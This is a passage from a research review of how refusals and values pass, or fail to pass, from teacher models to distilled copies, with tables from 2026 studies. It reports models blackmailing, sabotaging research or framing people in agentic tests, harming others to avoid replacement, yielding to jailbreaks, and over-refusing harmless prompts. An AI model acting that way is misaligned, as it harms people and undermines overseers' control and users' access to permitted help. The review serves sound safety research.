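Budathoki and colleagues started from assistants that refused most harmful requests, so their copies' refusal rates had further to fall. They used three pairs of models, each with a larger teacher and a smaller copy from the same company. They trained the copies on dolly-15k, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The loss gave equal weight to matching the teacher's full token probabilities and to reproducing the data set's own answers.

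Each copy was trained in plain text and again in the chat format. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Copy's base model | Test | Before copying | After copying, plain format | After copying, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
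| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

These copies lost some of their own refusals, most of all in the chat format. But on AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions, every copy still complied with fewer than 6% of requests.

The teacher doesn't seem to have caused the loss. Budathoki and colleagues also trained the Qwen model in the chat format on the data set's own answers instead of a teacher's. It then complied with 31.9% of the HarmBench requests and 41.7% of those in SORRY-Bench, about the same as with the teacher. So training on harmless examples was enough to weaken this model's refusals.

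Part of the benefit of the plain format, which looks like an easy protection, depends on how the copy is tested. When the researchers also gave the harmful requests in plain format, the Qwen copy trained that way complied with 57.7% of SORRY-Bench, up from 44.9% for its base model. The Gemma copy complied with 41.0%, up from 19.9%. Some of the damage apparently showed up only in the format used in training, so the usual chat test missed it.

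Training on harmless answers doesn't always weaken a copy's refusals. Konig and colleagues deliberately weakened the teachers in their main experiment, but they also trained two control copies on harmless answers from normal teachers. The Llama-2 control complied with 2% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for its teacher, and the Qwen2.5 control with 6%, compared with 4%. However, each control started from the same model as its teacher, so it would already have given similar answers and needed to change much less than a model trained to copy a different company's model.

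### What reasoning copies keep

Most people who copy a model want its reasoning ability, so the loss of refusals in reasoning models matters more than the loss in models trained on everyday instructions. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of making a reasoning model: fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. They compared each resulting model with an ordinary assistant from the same family, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

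The distilled models kept some safeguards and improved on others. Under neutral instructions, their average toxicity score was 20.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, close to the ordinary assistants' 17.7. They were better than the ordinary assistants at protecting personal details that appeared earlier in a conversation. When the conversation included examples of refusing to disclose such details, the distilled models leaked them 5% of the time, compared with 22% for the ordinary assistants. When the examples encouraged disclosure, the figures were 50% and 97%.

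On other measures the distilled models did worse. They gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of prompts, up from 4.9%, and they more often tried to answer questions about events after their training. The largest change was in an adversarial test, where the share of harmful attempts that succeeded rose from 20% to 80%.

Yet these models also refused 32% of ordinary moral questions, such as whether some everyday act was acceptable, while the ordinary assistants refused 0.5%. So they had become more likely to refuse some kinds of questions and less likely to refuse others, often inappropriately.

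It is hard to say how much of this the copies lost and how much they never had. Kini and colleagues compared one of the distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with the assistant Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But DeepSeek built the distilled model from a different model in the same family, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which would be expected to refuse much less.

The distinction between distillation and fine-tuning is also unclear. The fine-tuned group includes s1.1, which was trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 too and is therefore another copy of the same teacher. The fine-tuned models had an average toxicity score of 41.9, twice that of the distilled ones. If copies with overlapping teachers can differ this much, the base model and the details of training probably matter at least as much as the teacher.

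### Training on refusals themselves

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained copies on answers that included refusals and found that the copies became less safe. A developer might have expected this training to help if copies lack refusals because harmless answers never show any.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages and trained three open assistants on its responses. They then tested the copies on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. O1-mini gave unsafe responses to only 3.1% of these. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from each copy, including a later version trained only on o1-mini's simplest refusals.

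| Copy's base model | Before training | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma became much less safe, by 16.6 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, its average was 19.7%, so the rise was not due to chance in a single run. Qwen's smaller rise also held up, but Llama's was not statistically significant. The effect also appeared in a larger Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, where the rise was 6.8 points. Training all the weights of the small Gemma model, instead of using LoRA, gave 19.8%.

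Zhang and colleagues think part of the cause was the kind of response o1-mini gave. When a prompt was sensitive but partly legitimate, o1-mini often answered part of it and avoided the rest. A judging model classed 33% of the responses as such borderline cases and 57% as simple refusals. The borderline cases included discussions of controversial history, role-play that o1-mini steered away from harm, and multiple-choice questions about which of several responses was safe.

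Suppose someone asks about the use of poison gas in the First World War. A careful teacher might describe its effects on soldiers and on later treaties, but leave out how the gas was made. The answer is long and helpful, and nothing in it shows that the teacher chose to omit anything. A copy trained on it can easily learn to answer questions about chemical weapons without learning which details to leave out.

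The later training run supports this account. Without the borderline responses, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before any training, and Gemma's rise shrank from 16.6 points to 7. But removing those responses also left far fewer examples. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a comparison run with the same number of responses removed at random.

They suggest two other causes. One is that copying magnified o1-mini's own rare failures. The other, which they consider the most significant of the three, is that narrow training made the copies forget what they had learned before. The copies did forget some of it, since their scores on a set of school mathematics problems fell by about 5 to 8 points. But after training on simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer and yet remained worse at mathematics, so forgetting can't explain the whole loss of safety.

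Part of Qwen's rise in unsafe responses may also have come from better language skills. Before training, 87% of its responses to Swahili prompts were unusable, which kept them from being unsafe. After training, that share fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of unsafe responses rose by a similar amount.

A copy can therefore learn refusals from text that shows them plainly, at least with some base models. A copier who asks only harmless questions collects almost no such text, but may collect careful partial answers on sensitive subjects, which seem to be what did harm here. A teacher's caution might carry over better if the teacher said what it was leaving out and why, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

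### Refusals in copies of careful and careless teachers

*Imprinting* measured refusals in the same copies whose decisions had shifted towards their teachers' acceptance or avoidance of harm. The table gives the percentage of SORRY-Bench requests the copies complied with.

| Teachers built from | Copy's base model | Before copying | Copy of the unaltered teacher | Copy of the harm-accepting teacher | Copy of the harm-avoiding teacher |
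|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 48.9 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 68.0 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 32.7 | 24.6 | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 44.1 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 68.0 | 67.5 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 32.7 | 25.0 | 24.3 | 30.9 |

The teacher's disposition had no consistent effect on how often its copies complied. With the Mistral teachers, copies of the harm-avoiding teacher complied more often than copies of the harm-accepting teacher on both SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. With the Qwen teachers, the order varied from copy to copy.

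The teachers' own refusals had hardly changed, so this result doesn't show that refusals can't be passed on. The unaltered Qwen3-32B complied with 29.1% of SORRY-Bench requests, the harm-accepting version with 30.7% and the harm-avoiding version with 31.4%. None of the differences on either test was statistically significant, for the Qwen or the Mistral teachers. The more useful finding is that training made the teachers weigh harm differently in their decisions without significantly changing how often they refused.

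The base models seem to have mattered more. Every Qwen2.5 copy complied with more requests than its base model, and every Granite copy complied with fewer. Granite can't have learned its extra refusals by imitating the Mistral teacher, which complied with 54% of the requests when Granite complied with 33%. Qwen2.5 also can't have lost refusals by imitating Qwen3-32B, which refused more often than Qwen2.5 did. Only Ministral's results suggest an influence from the teacher. Ministral improved by 10 points with the unaltered Qwen teacher and stayed about the same with the more compliant Mistral one.

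Training on harmless science answers therefore doesn't always weaken refusals. Two of the three base models refused more often after training on the Qwen teachers' answers, although these answers contained no refusals. It is unknown why Granite came to refuse more often and Qwen2.5 less often. Both were finished assistants of similar size and received the same data and the same kind of training.

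### When the teacher's refusals are weaker

For a direct test, a researcher needs a teacher whose refusals have changed. Konig and colleagues made such teachers by weakening refusal in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to five different degrees. Each teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. They tested teachers and copies on 100 harmful requests and calculated how much of the teacher's change had passed on:

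$$\tau=\frac{c_{\text{weak}}-c_{\text{control}}}{t_{\text{weak}}-t_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $t$ is the percentage of harmful requests that a teacher complied with, and $c$ is the percentage for its copy. A $\tau$ of 0 means nothing passed to the copy, and 1 means the copy changed as much as the teacher. The most weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92% of requests, compared with 4% for the normal one. Its copy complied with 60%, compared with 6% for the control copy, so $\tau=54/88$, about 0.61.

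Smaller changes in the Qwen teacher also passed to its copies. When the teacher complied with 23% of requests, its copy complied with 12%, and when the teacher complied with 59%, its copy complied with 25%. The Llama-2 teacher had to change more before its copies changed much. Its copies complied with no more than 5% of requests even when the teacher complied with 45%, but when the teacher complied with 94%, its copy complied with 25%.

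So training on harmless answers can change a copy's refusals to be more like its teacher's. But the teacher and copy started from the same weights, which is when hidden signals pass most easily. Konig and colleagues limit their conclusion to copying within a family of models, so it doesn't cover unauthorised copies of closed models.

The experiment also didn't test whether a teacher with unusually firm refusals makes its copies refuse more. That would be hard to test with these models, because the normal Llama-2 teacher already refused 99 of the 100 requests. A better test would start with a copy that refuses few harmful requests, like the Llama-3 model in the medical study, and train it on answers from teachers that differ in how firmly they refuse.

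### A refusal tied to a rare cue

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared a broad trait with a narrow one in the same set-up, using small Qwen and Gemma models as teachers and copies. The broad trait was knowledge a teacher had gained by training on a test's questions. The narrow trait was a habit of refusing any request that contained a rare cue, even if the request was harmless.

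A broad trait, better performance on science tests, passed to copies through ordinary text. When a teacher had trained on GPQA, a difficult science test, copies trained on its answers to 3,000 everyday questions gained an average of 4.8 percentage points on that test. That is only about ten more correct answers out of 198, and the researchers mostly ran each version once. The evidence is clearer on ARC-Challenge, a longer set of school science questions. The smallest Qwen model rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on the answers of a teacher that had trained on ARC-Challenge practice questions, but scored 49.2% after training on an ordinary teacher's answers.

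Copies trained on the teachers' text didn't learn the narrow refusal. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests that contained the cue, while these copies refused 1.7% on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for the base models. Copies trained on the teachers' token probabilities instead refused about 20% on average, and one refused 85.5%.

Having a teacher's probabilities as well as its text can make a large difference for rare behaviour. Suppose a teacher has a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing an ordinary chemistry question. A copier who collects 25,000 answers would expect 0.25 refusals and has a 78% chance of seeing none. A copier with access to the probabilities can see that small chance on every question and train the copy to match it.

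Ordinary refusals might pass to a copy more easily than the one in this experiment, which depended on an arbitrary cue that nothing in a normal question resembled. Harmfulness comes in degrees, and many ordinary questions about medicines or chemicals come close to being harmful. Most base models can also already roughly distinguish harmful from harmless requests, so a faint sign of caution might affect them more than a faint sign of an arbitrary rule. The experiment gives a reason to expect refusals to pass poorly through text, but it doesn't establish how poorly.

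### Why a disposition might cross when a refusal doesn't

One reason may be that a model refuses only certain requests, while a disposition can show in many ordinary tasks. The contrast in Mansurov and colleagues' results fits this explanation, and Konig and colleagues' results can fit it too. The weakened teachers in Konig and colleagues' study did pass something on, but the weakening had changed how they processed every question, including the harmless ones, even though the change showed most clearly on harmful requests.

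The way training answers begin may also matter. *Imprinting* cites a finding by Xiangyu Qi and others that a model's safety can depend heavily on the first few tokens of its response. A model that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that opens with the first step of a solution tends to continue the solution. Nearly all harmless training answers start on the task right away, which trains the copy to do the same. A few thousand such examples could weaken its habit of opening with a refusal, even though none of them is about harm.

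The signs of a disposition are spread more widely through an answer. In *Imprinting*, the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding Qwen teachers would have chosen different words at about eleven places in an average answer, not only in the opening, and a copy could learn from all of them.

A third explanation is that refusal could be easy to disturb by accident because it depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Konig and colleagues draw on research by Andy Arditi and others that found this dependence in chat models. Budathoki and colleagues looked for such a disturbance in their copies by measuring the direction that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. After training in the plain format, the new direction was almost the same as the old one, with a cosine of 0.97 to 0.99. After training in the chat format, the cosine fell to 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen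 and 0.75 in Llama. In Gemma, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction also shrank by more than half.

These measurements only partly match the models' behaviour. In Llama, plain-format training left both the direction and the gap almost intact, yet compliance on HarmBench rose from 12% to 30%. Also, a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may reflect how the model recognises harm rather than how it decides to refuse, and other researchers have found that these two processes are separate. The single direction therefore plausibly explains why refusals are fragile, but these measurements don't establish that it does.

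The simplicity of the internal change behind refusals is a weaker explanation for why copies fail to acquire them. A simple change might be easier to pass on than a complicated one, as long as the teacher and copy share their internal structure, and Konig and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. Between models from different companies, the teacher's refusal direction has no ready counterpart in the copy, so the copy has to learn from what the answers visibly contain.

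There is also evidence that a model can refuse more without seeing any refusals. Merzouk and colleagues produced this effect with personality statements, and Granite refused more after training on science answers. If a teacher's disposition to avoid harm were strong enough to change its own refusals, its copies' refusals might change too. In *Imprinting*, the disposition didn't change the teachers' own refusals, so the experiment didn't test this possibility.

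### Testing models accused of being copies

As with GLM-5.3, a safety test of a finished commercial model can't isolate the effect of copying. Another reason is that a model can lose refusals without a teacher, as the Qwen model trained on dolly-15k's own answers did. A company that had never copied another model could therefore release an equally unsafe one after ordinary training on mathematics and code.

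A high refusal rate would be just as hard to interpret, because the company might have added refusals after the copying, or its base model might have kept its own refusals, as Granite did. To tell which happened, government testers would need the company to give them the model from just before the copying and the answers it was then trained on. Regulators can still test the released model to learn how dangerous it is, which may be what they most need to know.

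## Do explanations and self-description teach more than examples?

Most of the answers that copies learned from in these experiments didn't mention values. A teacher trained to pass on its values would also explain its choices and sometimes describe itself, because a careful choice alone doesn't show why the teacher was careful. There is good theoretical reason to think that examples leave the teacher's motive unclear. Experiments from 2026 suggest that explanations can help, but in nearly all of them developers were training their own models.

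### What examples leave open

The table compares two hypothetical AI models running a pharmacy counter. One aims to keep people from harm, and the other aims to follow the pharmacy's written rules.

| Situation | Agent that avoids harm | Agent that follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A prescription is for ten times the usual dose | Holds it and calls the doctor | Holds it and calls the doctor |
| A box of tablets is past its expiry date | Throws it away | Throws it away |
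| A caller asks what a neighbour is taking | Declines to answer | Declines to answer |
| Three customers faint after taking tablets from a batch that passed every check, and no rule covers this | Stops selling the batch | Goes on selling the batch |

Even a million examples like the first three would not be enough for a copy to work out which agent it was imitating. The example with the fainting customers distinguishes these two agents, but an agent that only feared lawsuits would also stop selling the batch.

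Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers represent the goals as a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and assume that the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the same behaviour can be the best one under many different reward functions.

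The reason is that behaviour gives only inequalities. Let $\pi(s)$ be what the agent does in situation $s$, and let $Q^{\pi}_R(s,a)$ be the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as usual. The agent's behaviour is the best possible under $R$ when

$$Q^{\pi}_R(s,\pi(s))\;\geq\;Q^{\pi}_R(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, since it makes both sides zero. Because $Q$ adds up rewards, any mix of two reward functions that meet the condition also meets it. If avoiding harm and following rules both fit what the pharmacy agent did, then so does a mix with 99% of the weight on following rules and 1% on avoiding harm.

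More data doesn't always help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several reward functions usually fit even infinite data. This is often harmless because they all lead to the same outcome, but it causes problems when the situation changes. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), many kinds of data are enough to find the best behaviour in a fixed environment, but a very wide range of them are too ambiguous for use in a new one. A copy trained on harmless questions faces such a change when it gets a harmful request.

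Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to infer the values of an agent that makes mistakes, even if "avoids harm" is simpler than a long list of rules. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the rewards into behaviour $\pi$, well or badly, so that $p(R)=\pi$. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the rewards.

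Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. By this measure, three absurd accounts of the pharmacy agent are among the simplest:

- It wants nothing, and its planner just produces the behaviour it shows.
- It wants to do exactly what it does, whatever that is.
- It wants the opposite of what it does, and always picks the worst action by its own lights.

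An implausible account of an agent's behaviour can be little longer than a description of that behaviour. A sensible account, such as that the agent wants to protect customers but overlooks things when the shop is busy, must describe the same behaviour and also separate the mistakes from the intentions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what agents value or how they go wrong, which observation can't provide. Part of their argument is informal, because the length of a program that expresses an account depends on the programming language.

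None of this shows that a copy will acquire the wrong values. According to the persona account, a language model has already learned what people who double-check a dose tend to be like, and an explanation could draw on that. An explanation is still just more behaviour, since an agent that cared only about rules could also write that it doesn't want anyone to get hurt. But if people who give that reason usually act on it in other situations too, a model that has learned the connection from their writing may do the same.

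### Examples with and without reasons

The best-known experiment on this is in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in tests where it works for a fictional organisation and can get its way by unethical means. In three tests, it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things, averaged over the three tests, after further training on different data.

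| Further training | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI passing up similar chances | about 30 million | 15% |
| Such examples with more ethical deliberation | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI did the right thing in every plain example, in a scene much like the tests, yet training on these examples removed only a third of the misbehaviour. To get examples with more deliberation, the researchers gave the model that wrote them an extra instruction, which they deleted before training. The instruction that worked best was to be open about uncertainty, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to humans.

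This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the plain examples already contained some moral reasoning. In one of them, an AI that assesses damaged ships decides against sabotaging a rival system because doing so would compromise its own integrity. The extra instruction asked for particular values, such as honesty and deference, as well as more thought. The better examples may have taught more in part because they showed these values more clearly.

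The advice is the most relevant part of the study for copying, because in these conversations the user has the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. One user, who designs cyber defences for a power grid, asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to cut off without human approval. Claude doesn't name a figure, saying that it doesn't know the grid well enough and that the people responsible for the service should decide. It then suggests immediate automatic action only where a mistake is easy to reverse. A copier could easily collect an answer like this, which is also the kind of professional advice customers pay for.

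The advice worked only when the answers were very good. As a last step in preparing them, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly below the original 22%. So a teacher whose answers to ethical questions are only average might pass on almost nothing.

Kutasov and colleagues turned off the model's private reasoning for all of these data, so the deliberation was in the answers users see. A company that hides its models' reasoning could therefore still give copiers explanations of this kind in the answers.

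The researchers tested the method mainly on Claude models, some of which had already been through Anthropic's safety training. The explanations may have brought out values that Claude already had but applied too narrowly. This fits the researchers' view that the misbehaviour arose mostly because earlier safety training consisted of chats and did not cover tool use. The explanations would have less to bring out in a copy built on a base model with weaker values.

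There is also evidence that practice can generalise well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training. Kutasov and colleagues got a small improvement by adding unused tools and more varied instructions to their safety training, without changing what users asked for. Varied examples may do some of what explanations do, because they rule out some of the narrower readings, such as that an agent should be careful only in pharmacies.

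### Documents about the model's character

A developer can also train a model on documents that describe its character, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of blog posts, papers and stories about how an AI thinks and behaves, and the developer trains on them as if they were ordinary web pages. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution together with stories in which an AI acts well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Their starting models had less safety training than Sonnet 4, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 22% in the table.

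The researchers added stories because stories can give a character's reasons as well as its actions. Many described an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in an awkward conversation. The researchers don't know whether these themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

The researchers also turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about the model's values and the model answers. The documents taught the content of the constitution better, especially on tests of recall, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. A copier collects chats, so any self-descriptions in a teacher's answers come in the format that taught less well. The researchers suspect that a model trained in chats to state unfamiliar facts about itself may partly learn to make such facts up.

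A second difficulty is that a model may not apply a description of Claude to itself. After the training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and some of this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A copy that its maker sells under another name might likewise learn much about Claude's values without adopting them.

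### The same examples, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that reasons can settle what examples leave open. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that gave affordability as the reason for preferring certain cheeses, and another copy on documents that gave American values as the reason. They then trained both copies on identical chats in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Either reason could explain the preferences in the chats.

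The first model then preferred cheaper things in art, fashion and transport. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly, so the examples contributed too.

Li and colleagues then applied the method, known as model spec midtraining, to a more serious problem, that of models doing harm to avoid being replaced. They wrote a specification, or spec, explaining how an AI should regard its own replacement and why. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the spec, then on short conversations that followed it. In tests where the model worked as a company's email agent and had the chance to do this kind of harm, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents, lowered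 the rates only to 48% and 14%.

With up to 80,000 example conversations, the second model did about as well without the documents, provided the examples included reasoning. On this test, the documents therefore greatly reduced the data needed but didn't produce a better result than enough examples with reasoning.

Li and colleagues compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They wrote three specs from the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many narrower rules, at the same length as the second. Both longer specs led to better behaviour than the bare rules, but explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. The older Qwen model did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations. For the newer one,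 the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Like the chats in the cheese experiment, a teacher's ordinary answers show preferences without giving the reasons for them. What a copy learns from these answers may therefore depend on what its base model was trained on earlier, which the teacher's developer doesn't control. The same careful answers could teach one base model to protect people and another to write tidy code. If the teacher gave its reasons in its answers, this dependence would be weaker, but in Li and colleagues' experiments the reasons came in a separate stage of training, with 41 million tokens of documents almost entirely about those reasons.

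### How easily other examples override the reasons

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust such effects are. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter that shares out work fairly or by price. They trained models on documents describing clerks that followed one rule or the other, using 190 million tokens in the main runs. They then trained the models on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew chosen by the charter was also the cheapest.

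When the charter later called for a crew that was not the cheapest, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese result. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After that, the first model chose the charter crew 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

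A few clear examples therefore outweighed a very large number of descriptions, so a small share of conflicting examples could undo what many more explanations had taught. Someone training a copy might add such examples unintentionally by mixing in answers from a less careful teacher. The teacher might also supply them, as Claude did when it noted the harm to dating-app users in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies.

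Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples, so the models knew them only from the documents. Reading the charter raised how often the larger of two models followed these rules from 19% to 53%, and the smaller from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers also removed every worked case of the two rules from the documents, leaving only general descriptions. In a second setting, with an invented programming language, models used the rules missing from the examples less as training went on. This suggests that a teacher's stated concern for people may not carry over to requests unlike any in the training data.

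The experiments are small and artificial. The researchers mostly ran each version once, and they expect that leading companies have better methods. Even so, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similar trouble with a model the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well and another on as much text about AIs that behave badly. Both then learned to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions differed as expected. On realistic tests as an agent, they did not differ significantly on average, and the version trained on text about bad AIs did better on one test of concern for human well-being.

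Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that their later training also aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's deliberately included no safety training. An indifferent copier's data look more like OpenAI's. OpenAI's documents also described AIs choosing between a good and a bad action in set scenarios, while Anthropic's discussed a whole character and the reasons for it.

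### Saying and doing

After the 2% of contrary examples had changed their model's decisions, Baines and colleagues asked it about the charter, which it described and endorsed about as often as before. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew.

The same split appears in other work. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines models that judge an action wrong as observers but take it when they are the ones acting. In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a short list of good traits and on chats that showed them. The team reports that its early models could list the traits before they reliably acted on them. In the end, training on the chats improved scores on all four of the team's alignment tests, while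 training on the documents improved scores on most of them.

A model's stated values are some evidence of how it will behave. Among the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents, those that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But these models had all received the same kind of training, on detailed material about why Claude behaves as it does. A copy trained only on a teacher's descriptions of itself may improve much more in how it describes itself than in how it behaves.

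The strongest results for self-description come from latent personality alignment, which Merzouk and colleagues used to make a Qwen model refuse harmful requests. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) had earlier tried it on Llama models in *Latent Personality Alignment*. They trained each model to agree with 45 statements, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 others. As in the later work, they disturbed the model's internal activity during training, and no statement mentioned a harmful request.

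Llama 3's compliance with plainly worded harmful requests in HarmBench fell from 17% to 5%, and its average failure rate on other sets of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. The standard version of the method had little effect on Llama 2. Plain requests still succeeded 3% of the time, and most attacks worked nearly as often as before.

To test whether the personality mattered, Le and colleagues also trained Llama 3 towards the opposite answers. One kind of attack succeeded 26% of the time before any training, 6% after the normal training and 38% after the reversed training. This is good evidence that the content of the statements mattered. But in the later Qwen experiments, reversed answers could also make attacks less successful. Some of the protection probably comes from the personality and some from the disturbance, in proportions that differ from model to model.

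After training, Llama 3 was far too cautious, refusing 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts worded to look dangerous. Le and colleagues describe this as better calibrated than an older method, which refused 99.6%, but a model that refuses nearly all such prompts is not well calibrated by any ordinary standard. The Qwen model refused 66%, which was a large improvement.

A developer could train a teacher this way, and *Imprinting* did so by a related method. But *Imprinting* trained its copies on answers that contained no self-descriptions, so it doesn't show whether self-descriptions would teach a copy anything.

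### Copies that learned a teacher's safety reasoning

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained copies on explanations about harm written by a different model. They gave seven reasoning models, the teachers, harmful and harmless prompts, each with a written safety policy. The teachers reasoned about the policy and answered. The researchers then removed the policies, dropped answers that a safety classifier rejected, and trained six smaller assistants on the remaining reasoning and answers.

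The training helped some students much more than others. Under a persistent attack, the rate at which a Qwen student with seven billion parameters gave in fell from 68% to 18%. For a Llama student with one billion parameters, it fell only from 88% to 68%. Larger and safer teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. The smallest teachers also badly damaged their students' general abilities. A Qwen student with 14 billion parameters lost about half its performance on general tests after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

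The students' remaining unsafe answers often included reasoning like the teacher's, so the students had learned to deliberate but didn't always reach a safe conclusion. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, the students answered safely more than half the time on many of the prompts they had first answered unsafely.

The researchers traced the unsafe answers to the student's base model. The trained student's token probabilities were closer to those of the same model before training on unsafe answers than on safe ones. The researchers then had the student write eight answers and kept the one whose internal representation least resembled the base model's. Compared with taking a single answer, this cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, and by 22% to 48% in students that had also been through reinforcement learning.

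The selection method works better than chance, so the link to the base model is real in some sense, but this doesn't prove that behavior left over from the base model caused the unsafe answers. The training taught students to refuse harmful prompts after careful reasoning, so a safe answer will look less like the base model's answers than an unsafe one will, whatever caused the unsafe one.

These students had advantages that an ordinary copy would not. Their training data contained many harmful requests and the teachers' full reasoning, the teachers had the relevant policy in context, and a filter removed bad answers. If unsafe behaviour remained despite these advantages, a few explanations about database backups are unlikely to remove it. o1-mini's students became less safe after training on its answers to harmful prompts without its reasoning. That contrast is consistent with reasons being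 useful, but the two studies used different prompts, teachers and filters.

### What a copier's data would contain

In most of these experiments, the developer chose data about values and intended the result. A copier wants code, mathematics and work with tools, and its data contain few dilemmas and very little self-description. The amount needed may not be the main obstacle. If OpenThinker3's 1.2 million training examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, the 3 million tokens of advice that changed Claude would equal 0.25% of that data. Copiers who collect coaching, legal work or their own customers' questions could gather that much. But Kutasov and colleagues trained on the advice as a set, and no one has tested whether it still works when scattered among hundreds of times as much code.

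Of the three carriers, explanations have the strongest evidence. They worked as visible text, through supervised fine-tuning, and in answers to harmless questions, and these conditions also apply to copying. The evidence is about how a model acts when it has a chance to do wrong, so it is more relevant to the disposition to avoid harm than to refusals. The explanations tested were long discussions of hard choices. It is untested whether a copy with a different company's base model would also learn from the single sentence about refunds that a developer could reasonably attach to a deletion script.

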